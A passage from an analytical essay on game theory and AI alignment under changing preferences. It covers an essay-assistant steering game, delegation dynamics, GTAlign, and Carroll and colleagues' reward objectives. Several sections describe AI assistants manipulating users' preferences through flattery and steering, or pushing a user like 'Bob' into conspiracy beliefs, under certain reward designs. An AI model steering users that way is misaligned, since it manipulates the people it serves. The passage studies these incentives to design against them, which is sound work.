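A seller offering insurance at a price of 50 would gain from that reversal. In Liu's application, the insurer's revised α determines whether it buys cover from a reinsurer. If the reinsurer charges 25 per cent more than the expected payout, the insurer buys only when its revised α exceeds 0.2, so the reinsurer can sometimes profit by choosing signals that raise α above 0.2.

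## Checking when a fixed-utility equilibrium gives the wrong answer

With fixed utilities, the user in the essay game consults a neutral assistant. With changing utilities, the same user may stay away. In many other games the two methods give the same answer, and a fixed-utility analysis takes much less work. A modeller can put eight questions to any finished model to find out whether it is safe:

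1. Do all the selves of each player rank the remaining outcomes, and lotteries over them, in the same way?
2. If some selves disagree, does any of them choose differently as a result, including at points that play never reaches?
3. Could preferences move far enough to reverse a choice within the period the model covers?
4. Do the players foresee the change?
5. Would any player gain by causing it?
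6. Would a player whose preferences had changed still carry out the threats and promises in the solution?
7. Can each cell of the strategy table hold a single payoff for each player?
8. Does long-run behaviour depend on the preferences that players start with?

Fixed utilities are enough if the answer to question 1 is yes or the answer to question 2 or 3 is no. Otherwise, the remaining questions help find the error. They apply to both the user and the assistant because, as Hadfield and Koh point out, developers can retrain the assistant.

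### When fixed utilities are enough

The user's rankings before and after steering can differ without changing the solution. Suppose the user can also abandon the essay, and at first prefers keeping the goal, then abandoning the essay, then switching to finished drafts. If steering only reverses the order of the last two, the user keeps the goal either way. The assistant still gains nothing by steering, so the fixed-utility solution is still correct.

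The check needs to cover the choices players consider but don't make, as well as the ones they do make. In the essay game, the reversal comes after steering, which the assistant has to consider even though it never happens in the fixed-utility solution.

When players randomise, the equilibrium can change even if every player still ranks the outcomes in the same order, so the modeller has to solve the game again whenever the sizes of the utilities change. In the game of chicken from the section on nested games, each player cooperated with probability *b* − 1, where *b* was the payoff from another arena. Raising *b* from 1.4 to 1.6 raises the probability of cooperation from 0.4 to 0.6 without changing any player's ranking of the four outcomes.

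### A change that nobody causes

Suppose the user will lose interest in writing by Friday whatever the assistant does, and will then value keeping the goal at 1 and switching at 4. The assistant has no reason to steer, because the user will switch anyway and a neutral answer gives the assistant a payoff of 5, compared with 4.5 for steering. A fixed-utility analysis gets the assistant's move right but predicts that the user will consult and keep the goal.

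A user who foresees the change works alone, for the same reason as a sophisticated user who expects steering to succeed. A user who doesn't foresee it consults and then switches. An unforeseen change affects only later choices, but a foreseen one can also affect earlier ones. If the essay were due on Thursday, the change would come too late to matter.

### How the other errors show

With a *missed incentive to steer*, a move looks like pure waste, as steering does in the fixed-utility essay game. To check such a move, the modeller recalculates the mover's payoff using the utilities the other player would have after it.

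A threat can pass the usual test for empty threats and still fail, because the user's preferences may change before it is time to carry it out. Suppose an assistant stops tutoring once it has steered the user, who must then either cancel the subscription or accept finished drafts. Under the starting utilities, cancelling is worth 2 and the drafts are worth 0, so the threat to cancel satisfies subgame perfection and seems to deter steering. But a steered user values the drafts at 4 and cancelling at, say, 1, so they stay. To find this error, the modeller has to check each threat using the utilities the player would have when carrying it out.

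An *invalid collapse* occurs when a modeller turns the game tree into a payoff table even though one player's earlier and later selves value the outcomes differently. The modeller can spot the error when a cell needs two payoffs for the same player, as in the essay game with changing utilities.

The collapse can also fail for someone whose tastes never change. Under the independence axiom of standard utility theory, a person's choice between two gambles doesn't depend on anything the gambles have in common. Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler note that in many models, people who violate this axiom also change their ranking partway through a multi-stage gamble. Mathematically, that looks the same as a change in utilities.

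### Rest points and a user who learns to delegate

A small example makes the error in long-run behaviour easy to see. A user's taste for delegating tasks to an assistant is *w*, a number between 0 and 1. In each round, the user delegates (*a* = 1) if *w* exceeds 0.5 and otherwise does the task alone (*a* = 0). *w* then changes by 0.2(*a* − *w*), so delegating strengthens the taste and working alone weakens it.

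| Rounds completed | *w*, starting from 0.45 | *w*, after a single push of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.712 |
| 3 | 0.230 | 0.770 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.952 |

A *rest point* is a pair of behaviour and preferences in which each reproduces the other. This example has two rest points. A user with *w* = 0 never delegates, which keeps *w* at 0, and a user with *w* = 1 always delegates, which keeps it at 1. A rest point is *stable* if the user returns to it after any sufficiently small push. Both are stable, and the tipping point between them is 0.5.

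If users could delegate part of a round's work, a user with *w* = 0.5 who delegated half of it would also be at a rest point. That rest point would be unstable, because even a tiny change would move *w* towards 0 or 1.

A model with a fixed taste correctly predicts that a user with *w* = 0.45 won't delegate, but it gets the effect of temporary offers wrong. Suppose the developer offers one free round, which makes delegating worth an extra 0.1 in that round only. The user delegates once. With a fixed taste, they would then go back to working alone. But in this example, delegating once raises *w* from 0.45 to 0.56, so they keep delegating after the offer ends, even though the developer said nothing to persuade them.

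The timing of the push also matters. After one round of working alone, the user's taste, *w*, has fallen to 0.36, and a push of 0.1 raises it only to 0.46. If the assistant repeats that push every round, *w* approaches 0.5 but never passes it. With pushes of 0.11, *w* passes 0.5 on the fourth. A modeller who tests only one push could wrongly conclude that steering doesn't work.

We can also measure how firmly a user is settled by counting the rounds it takes to change their choice. Someone at *w* = 0 has to delegate for four rounds in a row before they would choose to keep delegating. Someone at *w* = 1 has to go four rounds without the assistant before they would choose to stop using it, because *w* is still 0.512 after three rounds.

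The answer to question 3 on the checklist depends on how fast the user's taste moves and how far it starts from 0.5. If the taste moved by 0.001(*a* − *w*) instead, a user at 0.45 would need 96 rounds of delegation to pass 0.5, so a model covering 20 rounds could safely treat that user's taste as fixed. But even at this slow rate, a user at 0.4995 would pass 0.5 after one round.

Dependence on the starting point doesn't prove that preferences have changed. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person's skill and reliance on AI. Practice raises skill, and delegation lets it decay. If the share of delegated tasks is fixed, skill settles at the same level wherever it starts. For example, when decay is twice as strong as learning, delegating 30 per cent of tasks brings skill to about 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1.

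In the full model, people rely on AI more when it outperforms them and less when it doesn't. This produces two stable rest points, one with full skill and no delegation, and one with no skill and full delegation. Between them is a *saddle*, a rest point that attracts the person from some directions and repels them in others. The paths that lead into the saddle form the boundary between the two outcomes. If the AI's skill is 0.5, the saddle is where the person's skill is also 0.5 and they delegate a third of their tasks. A better AI moves the boundary so that more people end up with no skill.

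People's skills change in this model, but their tastes stay fixed because they always judge work by the same standard of performance. Stigler and Becker explain music and heroin consumption in much the same way.

Evolutionary game theory also studies stability, but usually the stability of the mix of strategies in a population. Its early models gave agents fixed types and matched them at random, and *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that real-world dynamics don't fit those assumptions. A modeller therefore can't simply apply the stability results from those models to users whose tastes change.

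### McCain's education and mobility games

In *Endogenous Preference and Coalition Formation*, the economist Roger McCain studies games in which groups of players can agree on joint moves, and he treats players' preferences as part of the outcome. When there are two outcomes, preference change causes no difficulty if a person prefers the same one regardless of which they are in. If they prefer whichever outcome they are in, both may be stable. If they always prefer the other one, they may go back and forth forever.

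In his education game, A has skills that B and C lack. If A teaches and both of the others study, all three reach an "advanced" state in which everyone is richer. Otherwise they stay in a "backward" state. B and C always prefer the advanced state. A also prefers it while poor, but once A is comfortable, A cares more about being ahead of the others and so prefers the backward state, where A's lead is larger.

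If people act on their current preferences, no outcome is stable. From the backward state, all three agree to advance. In the advanced state, A stops teaching and they return to the backward state. A fixed-utility model would not show this cycle, and its prediction would depend on when A's preferences were measured. If they were measured in the backward state, only the advanced state would be stable, and vice versa.

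McCain then supposes that people judge a move by the preferences they would have after it. A foresees regretting a move in either direction, so A blocks the advance from the backward state and stays in the advanced state. This foresight ends the cycle, but it makes the poorer state stable as well as the richer one.

In the mobility game, three people each live in a village or a city. The city is highly productive if all three live there and moderately productive if two do. People prefer to stay where they are, but after moving they come to prefer their new home. If everyone starts in a village, all three agree to move to the city together. But McCain assumes that if only some of them have moved, those still in a village prefer to stay, so a partly urban outcome is stable once they reach it.

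That assumption is debatable, because a villager is no more productive in the partly urban outcome than when everyone lived in villages, and would gain just as much from joining a city of three. Still, the game shows how people can get stuck at an outcome they would not have chosen at the start. McCain concludes in the slides that changing preferences may stabilise outcomes that seem to McCain to be inferior "from some reasonable points of view".

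If people in this game judge moves by their later preferences, they all end up in the city. McCain doubts that this is rational. Someone who has moved may prefer to stay partly to avoid paying moving costs again, and those later preferences leave out the cost of the first move. He also considers the broader objection that a person who foresaw everything could rank all the outcomes once, with moving costs and status included, and keep that ranking. That would be a fixed utility function over complete histories. He replies that real people don't reliably have that much foresight.

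### Running the checklist on GTAlign

*GTAlign*, the training method of Zhu and colleagues, teaches a language model to write out a payoff table for itself and the user before it replies. Zhu and colleagues give this example, with the user's payoff first:

| User's question | Direct answer | Answer plus a question | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Detailed | 0, 1 | 3, 3 | 2, 1 |

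The paper calls this a prisoner's dilemma in which both players have a reason to leave the cell worth 3 to each, but with these payoffs only the user does. Switching to a vague question would raise the user's payoff to 4, while deviating would lower the model's from 3 to 1. The order of moves also matters. If the user asks first and the model sees the question before responding, a vague question earns the user 1 and a detailed one earns 3, so backward induction already leads to the cell worth 3 to each.

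GTAlign's training rewards the model for √(*UL*), where *U* and *L* are scores for the user's and the model's welfare. Zhu and colleagues used it on a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Relative to other methods, it raised this combined score by 7.2 per cent and answer quality by 4.9 per cent across four sets of test questions, and by 10.5 and 7.4 per cent on three sets that differed from the training data. On a scale from 1 to 5, three people rated its answers 4.15 on average, compared with 3.73 for a version trained to imitate good answers and 3.46 for the original model. However, training on *U* alone produced higher user welfare on three of the four main test sets.

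Several of these results would hold even if users' preferences changed. The trained model solved 49.8 per cent of its maths problems, up from 17.1 per cent, and whether an answer is correct does not depend on the user's preferences. It also properly handled 94 per cent of ambiguous questions, up from 4 per cent. Preferences have little time to change within a single answer, so fixed utilities are reasonable for these tests.

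The remedy for vague questions is less robust to preference change. A clarifying question works because the user then gets 2 from supplying detail and only 1 from staying vague. Suppose that after months with a capable assistant, the user comes to dislike spelling things out, which lowers every payoff in the "detailed" row by 1.5. Supplying detail now yields 0.5, so the user stays vague. If the user instead comes to enjoy asking precise questions, and those payoffs rise by more than 1, detail is better in every column and the good cell becomes the only equilibrium. The remedy still works if the payoffs fall by less than 1, so a modeller would need to know how much such tastes change.

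The welfare scores could also become outdated. Answer quality has half the weight in *U*, and answer length and the time the user spends waiting or reading share the rest. Zhu and colleagues fixed these weights before training to keep the definition of welfare from shifting while they optimised for it. They also varied the weights by 0.1 and got broadly similar results, which suggests that small changes in taste matter little. But nobody in the rating study used the model repeatedly, so the study can't show whether people would still want the same balance after a month.

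The table also can't show an incentive to steer, because none of the model's three moves changes a later payoff. Zhu and colleagues recognise a related danger. A provider can edit the payoffs while the model is running, for instance when it changes its prices, and could do so to favour profitable replies. They argue that auditors can at least inspect an explicit table. An auditor would also need to check whether the user's payoffs in the table still match what the user wants, and whether the assistant had helped change those wants.

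### Does preference change explain too much?

The best defence of assuming fixed utilities is that a user's choices can show the assumption to be wrong. If a user picks tutoring over drafts, drafts over working alone, and working alone over tutoring, no single ranking of the three options fits. A model that lets preferences change freely can always explain these choices by assigning, at each choice, a utility of 1 to the option the user picked and 0 to everything else. That explanation would fit any behaviour, so it predicts nothing.

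Keeping utilities fixed doesn't guarantee that a model is testable. A person lives through each complete history only once, so a modeller can fit any path with one unchanging function by giving the observed history a utility of 1 and every other history 0. Models with fixed utilities and models with changing preferences both need further restrictions before evidence can count against them.

A modeller who includes preference change should state in advance which moves can cause it, and should measure preferences separately from the choices the model is meant to explain. The modeller should describe the change with a rule that has few parameters, and use the same rule for new users without adjusting it to fit each one. The rule should also yield at least one prediction that a fixed-utility model does not.

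The delegation example meets these conditions. Suppose a researcher has a reliable measure of *w* and sees it rise from 0.55 to 0.64 after one round of delegation. The rate must then be 0.2, so the rule predicts 0.712 for the next round. A reading of 0.65 would be evidence against the rule. The rule also predicts that committed delegators will return to the assistant after three rounds without it but not after four, whereas people with a fixed taste for delegating would return after any break.

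Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tested a rule of this kind, although theirs describes lost ability instead of changed taste. They fitted their three-parameter rule to 102 national maths scores from 15 countries. A separate straight line for each country fitted slightly more closely, but the lines used 30 parameters in total. On a standard measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the rule scored 521 and the lines 541.

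The law could have done worse in that comparison, so the result is informative. But Park and colleagues took each country's internet adoption as given, so they tested how technology use might erode ability, but not how ability in turn affects use, which is the feedback that creates two long-run outcomes. They also fitted the model to deskilling studies in four fields by choosing a separate forgetting rate for each observation. As they acknowledge, this left no data to test the model.

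## Judging an outcome when the user's preferences have moved

Two modellers can agree on every move in the essay game and still disagree about whether the assistant served the user. Both predict that the assistant will steer a naive user into finished drafts, a result worth 0 by the starting utilities and 4 by the changed ones. We can predict the moves using only each self's utilities when it has to choose, so after solving the game we still have to decide whose utilities count in judging the result.

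Judging also takes numbers that prediction didn't need. The earlier tables left out how a steered user would rate a life without steering, because a steered self can't go back and choose it. But anyone who asks whether steering made the user better off has to compare exactly those histories. Suppose the steered user would give 0.5 to working alone and 1 to learning from a neutral tutor:

| Result | Who gets it | Starting utilities | Changed utilities |
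|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | Sophisticated user | 2 | 0.5 |
| Consult, neutral, keep | User with a visible lock | 3 | 1 |
| Consult, steer, switch | Naive user | 0 | 4 |

The naive user does worst by one column and best by the other.

### When no policy is best by every preference

Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best according to every preference state the person could come to hold. To evaluate a policy by a preference state θ, they add up the rewards that θ assigns to every step, including steps at which the person holds other preferences. The essay game is normatively ambiguous because a neutral answer is best by the starting utilities (3 versus 0), while steering is best by the changed ones (4 versus 1).

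Making θ part of the state does not remove the ambiguity. A single reward function could then give one number to switching with the original preferences and another to switching after steering, but someone still has to choose the second number. A value of 4 means judging the switch by the user's changed preferences, while 0 means judging it by the starting ones. The obvious rule is to use whatever preferences the person holds at each step. As Carroll and colleagues point out, that is just real-time reward, which gave an AI a reason to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Any other rule also has to be argued for.

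The ratings alone can't determine which preferences should count either. In another of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or leave her alone. She hates being nudged when tired but wants it when energised, and her ratings are the same as Bob's, with a nudge in place of a conspiracy video. Yet many people would judge Bob's case by his preferences before the AI influenced him, and Diana's by her preferences afterwards. A rule based only on the ratings has to treat the two cases alike, so it must get one of them wrong.

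Spohn made a similar objection to decision trees, and one can again reply that the model leaves out something relevant. Carroll and colleagues accept this reply in principle, but doubt that anyone could get all the relevant information from real users.

### Seven objectives and where they fail

*r*ₜ(θ) is the reward at step *t* as judged from preference state θ, so real-time reward is Σ *r*ₜ(θₜ). Carroll and colleagues compare it with seven alternatives. The last column is for the case where steering always works and the user's preferences would stay the same without the assistant.

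| Objective | What the AI maximises, on average | Choice in the essay game |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θ₀) | Neutral |
| Final reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θₕ), where θₕ is the last preference state | Steer |
| Natural-shift reward | The sum over *t* and θ of P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × *r*ₜ(θ) | Neutral |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θₜ), using only policies that leave the path of θ as it would be under inaction | Neutral |
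| Myopic reward | *r*ₜ(θₜ) for the current step alone | Whichever reply the user enjoys more at the time |
| Privileged reward | Σ *r*ₜ(θ*), for one chosen state θ* | Depends on θ* |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | No single sum: Σ *r*ₜ(θ) must be at least as high as under inaction for every θ | Neutral |

*Initial reward* seems to remove any reason to change the user, since the AI gets no credit for satisfying new preferences. Its best-known failure is *lock-in*. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him believing in them, and will draw him back if he stops by chance. Retraining the AI on his latest preferences may not help, because if Bob still believes, he will ask for more of the same.

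Lock-in can also mean stopping someone from trying things. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which players come to enjoy whatever they do. After delivering one onion, a player who had cared only about serving plates would care equally about both jobs. A robot that serves the player's initial preferences therefore has a reason to keep the player away from the onions, even when picking one up would raise the team's score.

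*Final reward* judges an outcome by the preferences the user ends up with. This is appealing because people often understand an experience better once it is over, but the AI can influence those preferences. In an example where the AI plans for only one step, showing Bob a conspiracy video makes him a believer, and he then rates the outcome 100. Doing nothing gets a rating of 10. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between final reward and the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people compare answers after reading them.

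*Natural-shift reward* is meant to avoid lock-in by judging outcomes by the preferences the person would have had without the AI. Suppose, as in the invented experiment, that a tenth of students would come to prefer drafts without the AI. A kept goal then scores 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, and a switched one scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. But people's preferences can also develop badly without an AI. If someone would have drifted into gambling, this method rewards the AI for catering to a gambler's tastes.

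Under *constrained real-time reward*, the AI may not influence people's preferences at all and must satisfy the preferences they have at each moment. This rules out the good Spanish tutor as well as the flatterer. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues work through, the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

*Myopic reward* gives the AI the shortest possible planning horizon. The AI can still influence users in ways that please them immediately, as the clickbait example showed, and it is less useful because it can't plan ahead.

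*Privileged reward* works well if we know which preferences, θ*, are the right ones. Some researchers try to correct for a person's biases, and others appeal to what the person would want if they were better informed and thought more clearly. But nobody can put a user into that ideal state to find out what they would want, and using the objective requires us to choose θ* ourselves, which we had hoped to avoid.

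### Parfit's reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* to show that serving someone's initial preferences can change those preferences. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he comes to dislike it.

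An AI that scores everything by Derek's initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one. The later Derek rates each step at −10, so his ratings total −300 after 30 steps. The AI ignores these ratings because the ambitious Derek would have approved. Carroll and colleagues note that examples of this kind can make the later self arbitrarily unhappy.

Derek's preferences change as a side effect of the AI giving him what he asked for, and the AI gains nothing from the change. Even so, initial reward creates an influence incentive.

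Several of the other objectives fail here too. The AI still encourages Derek under natural-shift reward, since he would have stayed ambitious without it, and a myopic AI does the same. Under final reward, the AI encourages him at every step except the last, presumably so that the ambitious Derek returns in time to approve of the rest. Real-time reward, its constrained version and unambiguous desirability all leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues consider that acceptable, but it means Derek never does what he most wanted to do.

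### Putting the selves on one scale

If neither the earlier nor the later self should decide alone, we could try to add their utilities. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, Harsanyi's 1953 paper bases welfare under changing tastes on what people themselves prefer rather than on an outside standard. It assumes that we can compare a person's utilities before and after the change.

In the essay game, that assumption determines which outcome scores higher. Keeping the goal with a neutral tutor scores 3 + 1 = 4, and switching after steering scores 0 + 4 = 4, so the two tie. If we double the changed utilities, which still represent the same preferences, switching scores higher, 8 to 5. If we halve them, keeping scores higher, 3.5 to 2.

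The philosopher Richard Pettigrew accepts such comparisons between a person's past, present and future selves, and gives each self's values a weight. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, illustrate his proposal with Anne, who is deciding whether to settle down with a child or go on travelling. Her past self values settling down at 2 and travelling at 1, her present self values them at 1 and 2, and her future self values them at 2 and 1. With weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, settling down scores 1.4 and travelling 1.6, so she travels. If there are instead two possible future selves with a weight of 0.15 each, and one of them values settling down at 5 instead of 2, settling down scores 1.85 and Anne has the child.

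Pettigrew gives more weight to selves that are more closely connected with the present one, for example through shared memories or values. In the essay game, keeping the goal ranks higher whenever the starting self has more than half the weight. Before the conversation, a learner who despises ready-made essays would give little weight to a self who loves them, so this rule counts against steering. After the conversation, the steered self is the present one, so the same rule favours the drafts. Carroll and colleagues similarly warn that a person who reassesses the weights at every decision may make inconsistent plans.

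Another possible standard is whether the person would have chosen the new preferences. In a 2019 working paper, Douglas Bernheim and colleagues set out a theory in which people choose the preferences they expect to maximise their utility, within the limits of their open-mindedness. The theory describes behaviour, and Carroll and colleagues find its implications for what people ought to do unclear. As a standard, it could be very lenient. The best result available to the user rises from 3 to 4 after steering, so a user who compared only those numbers would choose the new preferences because they are easier to satisfy, while a user who scored both results by the starting utilities would refuse the change.

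### Requiring every self to agree

A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if it rates at least as highly as inaction under every preference state the person could reach. This criterion avoids comparing scales between preference states. Carroll and colleagues took it from the game-theoretic condition that nobody should lose by taking part in a deal. Among the policies that meet it, they choose one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other unambiguously desirable policy rates higher under one preference state and at least as high under all the rest.

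In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, so the situation is normatively ambiguous. But the present Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all consider staying undecided the worst outcome. The AI may therefore encourage either career, even though doing so will change what Taylor wants.

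The test generalises Pettigrew's proposal about nudges. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggested that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Pettigrew objected that a manipulated person may also approve afterwards, and proposed requiring approval both before and after. In the essay game, the naive user's outcome scores 4 by their later preferences but 0 by their original ones, so it passes Paul and Sunstein's test and fails Pettigrew's.

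Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always passes the test, so an AI that follows the test would probably do nothing in most real situations. In the essay game, however, the test also allows the AI to help. If inaction means that the user works alone, a neutral tutor raises the starting self's utility from 2 to 3 and the changed self's from 0.5 to 1, so the tutor passes the test and steering fails it.

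That result is fragile. Suppose the changed user finds tutoring so tedious that they would rather work alone, which they rate at 1.5. The neutral tutor now fails, because the changed user gets only 1 from it. The starting user loses a good tutor because of tastes they would have only if the assistant steered them. A modeller could exclude preference states that only manipulation can produce, but would then have to define manipulation.

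### Judging how the preferences changed

So far we have compared only results, but most people would judge a switch in preferences differently if a flatterer caused it than if a frank tutor did.

In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of preference that are relevant to judging such an outcome. *Meta-preferences* are about which preferences to have. For instance, a person may have racist instincts and wish they didn't. *Preference-change preferences* are about how preferences form. Someone may be happy to lose interest in essays after trying them for a year, but not after an hour of flattery.

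Franklin and colleagues draw on several existing accounts to separate permissible preference change from manipulation. Sunstein considers influence manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The philosopher Ben Colburn argues that subliminal influence undermines autonomy because people can't understand why they have the resulting preferences. On his account, induced addiction is unacceptable, while learning and deliberately working on one's own character are fine. Richard Thaler uses the slogan "nudge, not sludge" to condemn influence that discourages people from acting in their own interest, often by making the better option slow or complicated. Putting an essay assistant's tutoring mode behind three menus would be an example.

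Before the first conversation, a researcher could ask users how they would feel about different causes of change in their preferences. The questions might be "Would you mind coming to prefer finished drafts because the assistant kept praising its own?" and "Would you mind if it happened because you had tried writing and disliked it?" A user who says yes to the first and no to the second objects to the cause of the change, which the payoffs did not record. The DR-MDP has no separate component for such answers, though Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate moves from one preference state to another.

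Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. They also point out that ideal preferences, the ones a person would have after calm and informed reflection, themselves depend on meta-preferences, because some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments.

Strohmaier and Messerli discuss two further problems with relying on higher-order preferences. First, it isn't clear why these should have more authority than other preferences, since satisfying them can make a person less happy. Anne might want to be someone who wants children, have a child, and be miserable. Second, higher-order preferences can also change. An assistant that persuades a user to prefer drafts may also persuade them that wanting to be a writer was silly. Recording the user's higher-order preferences before the conversation protects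 against this, but only by letting the earlier self's preferences decide how the outcome is judged.

### Conditions on the whole path

*Constructive Alignment* turns such concerns into limits on how an AI may change someone over time. Kanwal and Tran treat alignment as a control problem, like keeping a vehicle within its lane. At each moment *t*, their model contains:

- the state of the world, *x*ₜ
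- the person's preferences, θₜ, in layers that run from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values
- the person's beliefs about the world, *b*ₜ
- the AI's action, *a*ₜ
- the design of the interaction, *m*ₜ, such as how the system presents options

All five affect the next world state, preferences and beliefs. A flattering reply is part of *a*, and a large "write it for me" button is part of *m*. Separating *a* from *m* helps show whether the trained model or the product's designers caused a change. Unlike the DR-MDP's single "cognitive state", separate beliefs and preferences also fit the tests described earlier.

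The AI maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole path, subject to five conditions:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Σ γᵗ*D*(θₜ, *x*ₜ, *b*ₜ) ≤ ε, where *D* measures conflict between layers of preference and γ discounts later conflict |
| Reflective endorsement | Dissatisfaction with the path, as judged from the final preferences, stays below a limit |
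| Bounded influence | The gap between average preferences with the AI and under a baseline stays below δ at every step and below *B* in total |
| Epistemic integrity | The expected error in beliefs that shape preferences never rises |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is of what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open (no formula) |

The naive user is a hard case for these conditions. Reflective endorsement doesn't help, because the changed user is delighted with the drafts. Inner coherence may make matters worse, because a user who enjoys drafts but still thinks of themselves as a writer is in conflict, and the assistant could remove the conflict by talking them out of that identity too. Epistemic integrity rules out the false claim that practice doesn't work, but not constant reminders of how much time a draft would save. Empowerment may count against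 an outcome where the user loses the ability to write, though without a formula we can't say how strongly.

The judgement therefore rests mostly on bounded influence, but a limit on the average change in preferences can miss large changes in individual users. Let θ be 0 for a user's starting preferences and 1 for the changed ones, and suppose steering works on one user in five. The average θ then rises by 0.2, which a limit of 0.25 per step would allow even though a fifth of users have changed completely. The limit also treats the frank tutor and the flatterer alike if they change the same number of people. A modeller could apply the limit to each user separately and combine it with the user's own preferences about how they change.

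Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measures, the limits and the baseline open, and say that their five conditions aren't the only reasonable ones. They also accept that a no-intervention baseline is wrong for some people. If someone's preferences are already heading towards addiction or violence, an AI that stays close to that path doesn't help them.

### Current wishes and the charge of paternalism

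If an assistant refuses to write drafts because the user earlier wanted lessons, the user can object that they are an adult, know what drafts are, and are asking for one now. Carroll and colleagues open their paper with a similar case. Alice, who has health problems, tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and help her order fast food.

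Strohmaier and Messerli report that the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs thinks people should maximise expected utility by their current beliefs and utilities, even if their tastes may change. One argument for this is that rationality is a matter of choosing good means to one's ends, and a person has no reason to pursue ends they have given up or haven't yet adopted. Another is that present preferences already include whatever concern people have for their future selves, so counting the future separately would count it twice. Ferreira, Gilboa and Maschler made the same point about the young saver.

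Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that this covers every case, because people can be in open conflict with their future selves. In their example, Luke values work and resents the thought that he will one day want to retire and go fishing. He might even save less money so that he can't.

Respecting the user's current wishes protects the user more than it first appears to, if the assistant does so before every move. When the assistant decides whether to steer, the learner's current utilities are 3 for a neutral answer and 0 for steering, so it answers neutrally. If the learner later loses interest for other reasons, the assistant writes the drafts. Such an assistant would encourage Derek while he was ambitious and stop once he was unhappy. But it would also keep showing Bob conspiracy videos if he already believed in the conspiracies, and it wouldn't protect anyone whom another system had changed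 before they met it.

The charge of paternalism is weaker when the person asked for the restraint. Odysseus's sailors kept him tied to the mast against his wishes at the time because he had told them to. Alice gave a similar instruction, and so did the essay user who paid for a lock on finished drafts. To override a steered user who never asked for a lock, the assistant or its developer would have to claim to know better than the user which self is the real one. Diana's trainer would have to make the same claim about Diana, who may be glad of the workout afterwards but may also have had good reasons to want to be left alone.

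### What a modeller has to declare

No calculation makes these choices, so a modeller should state them before presenting a verdict.

The first question is whose preferences count. For the essay game, I would report the starting and changed utilities side by side, as in the first table of this section, and say which column supports the conclusion. Anyone who adds the columns should also explain why they are on the same scale.

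Even when everyone agrees to use the user's starting utilities, the choice of a no-AI baseline can reverse the verdict on whether an assistant helped. With *p* = 0.2, a sophisticated user who consults a steering assistant gets 2.4 on average. The assistant has helped compared with working alone, which is worth 2, but has done harm compared with a neutral assistant, which is worth 3. A developer will tend to prefer the first comparison and a regulator the second. For a tutoring product, Kanwal and Tran suggest a third baseline, the change that a human tutor would have caused.

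Finally, the modeller has to say which influence is allowed, in terms specific enough to check in a transcript. A rule for the essay assistant might permit accurate evidence about practice and honest feedback on the user's writing, but forbid unsolicited praise of the assistant's own drafts. The rule should also cover users whose preferences have already changed. The assistant could write the drafts they now want but receive no extra reward for the switch, as with the reduced reward in the section on nested games. This would respect users' current wishes without training the assistant to bring them about.
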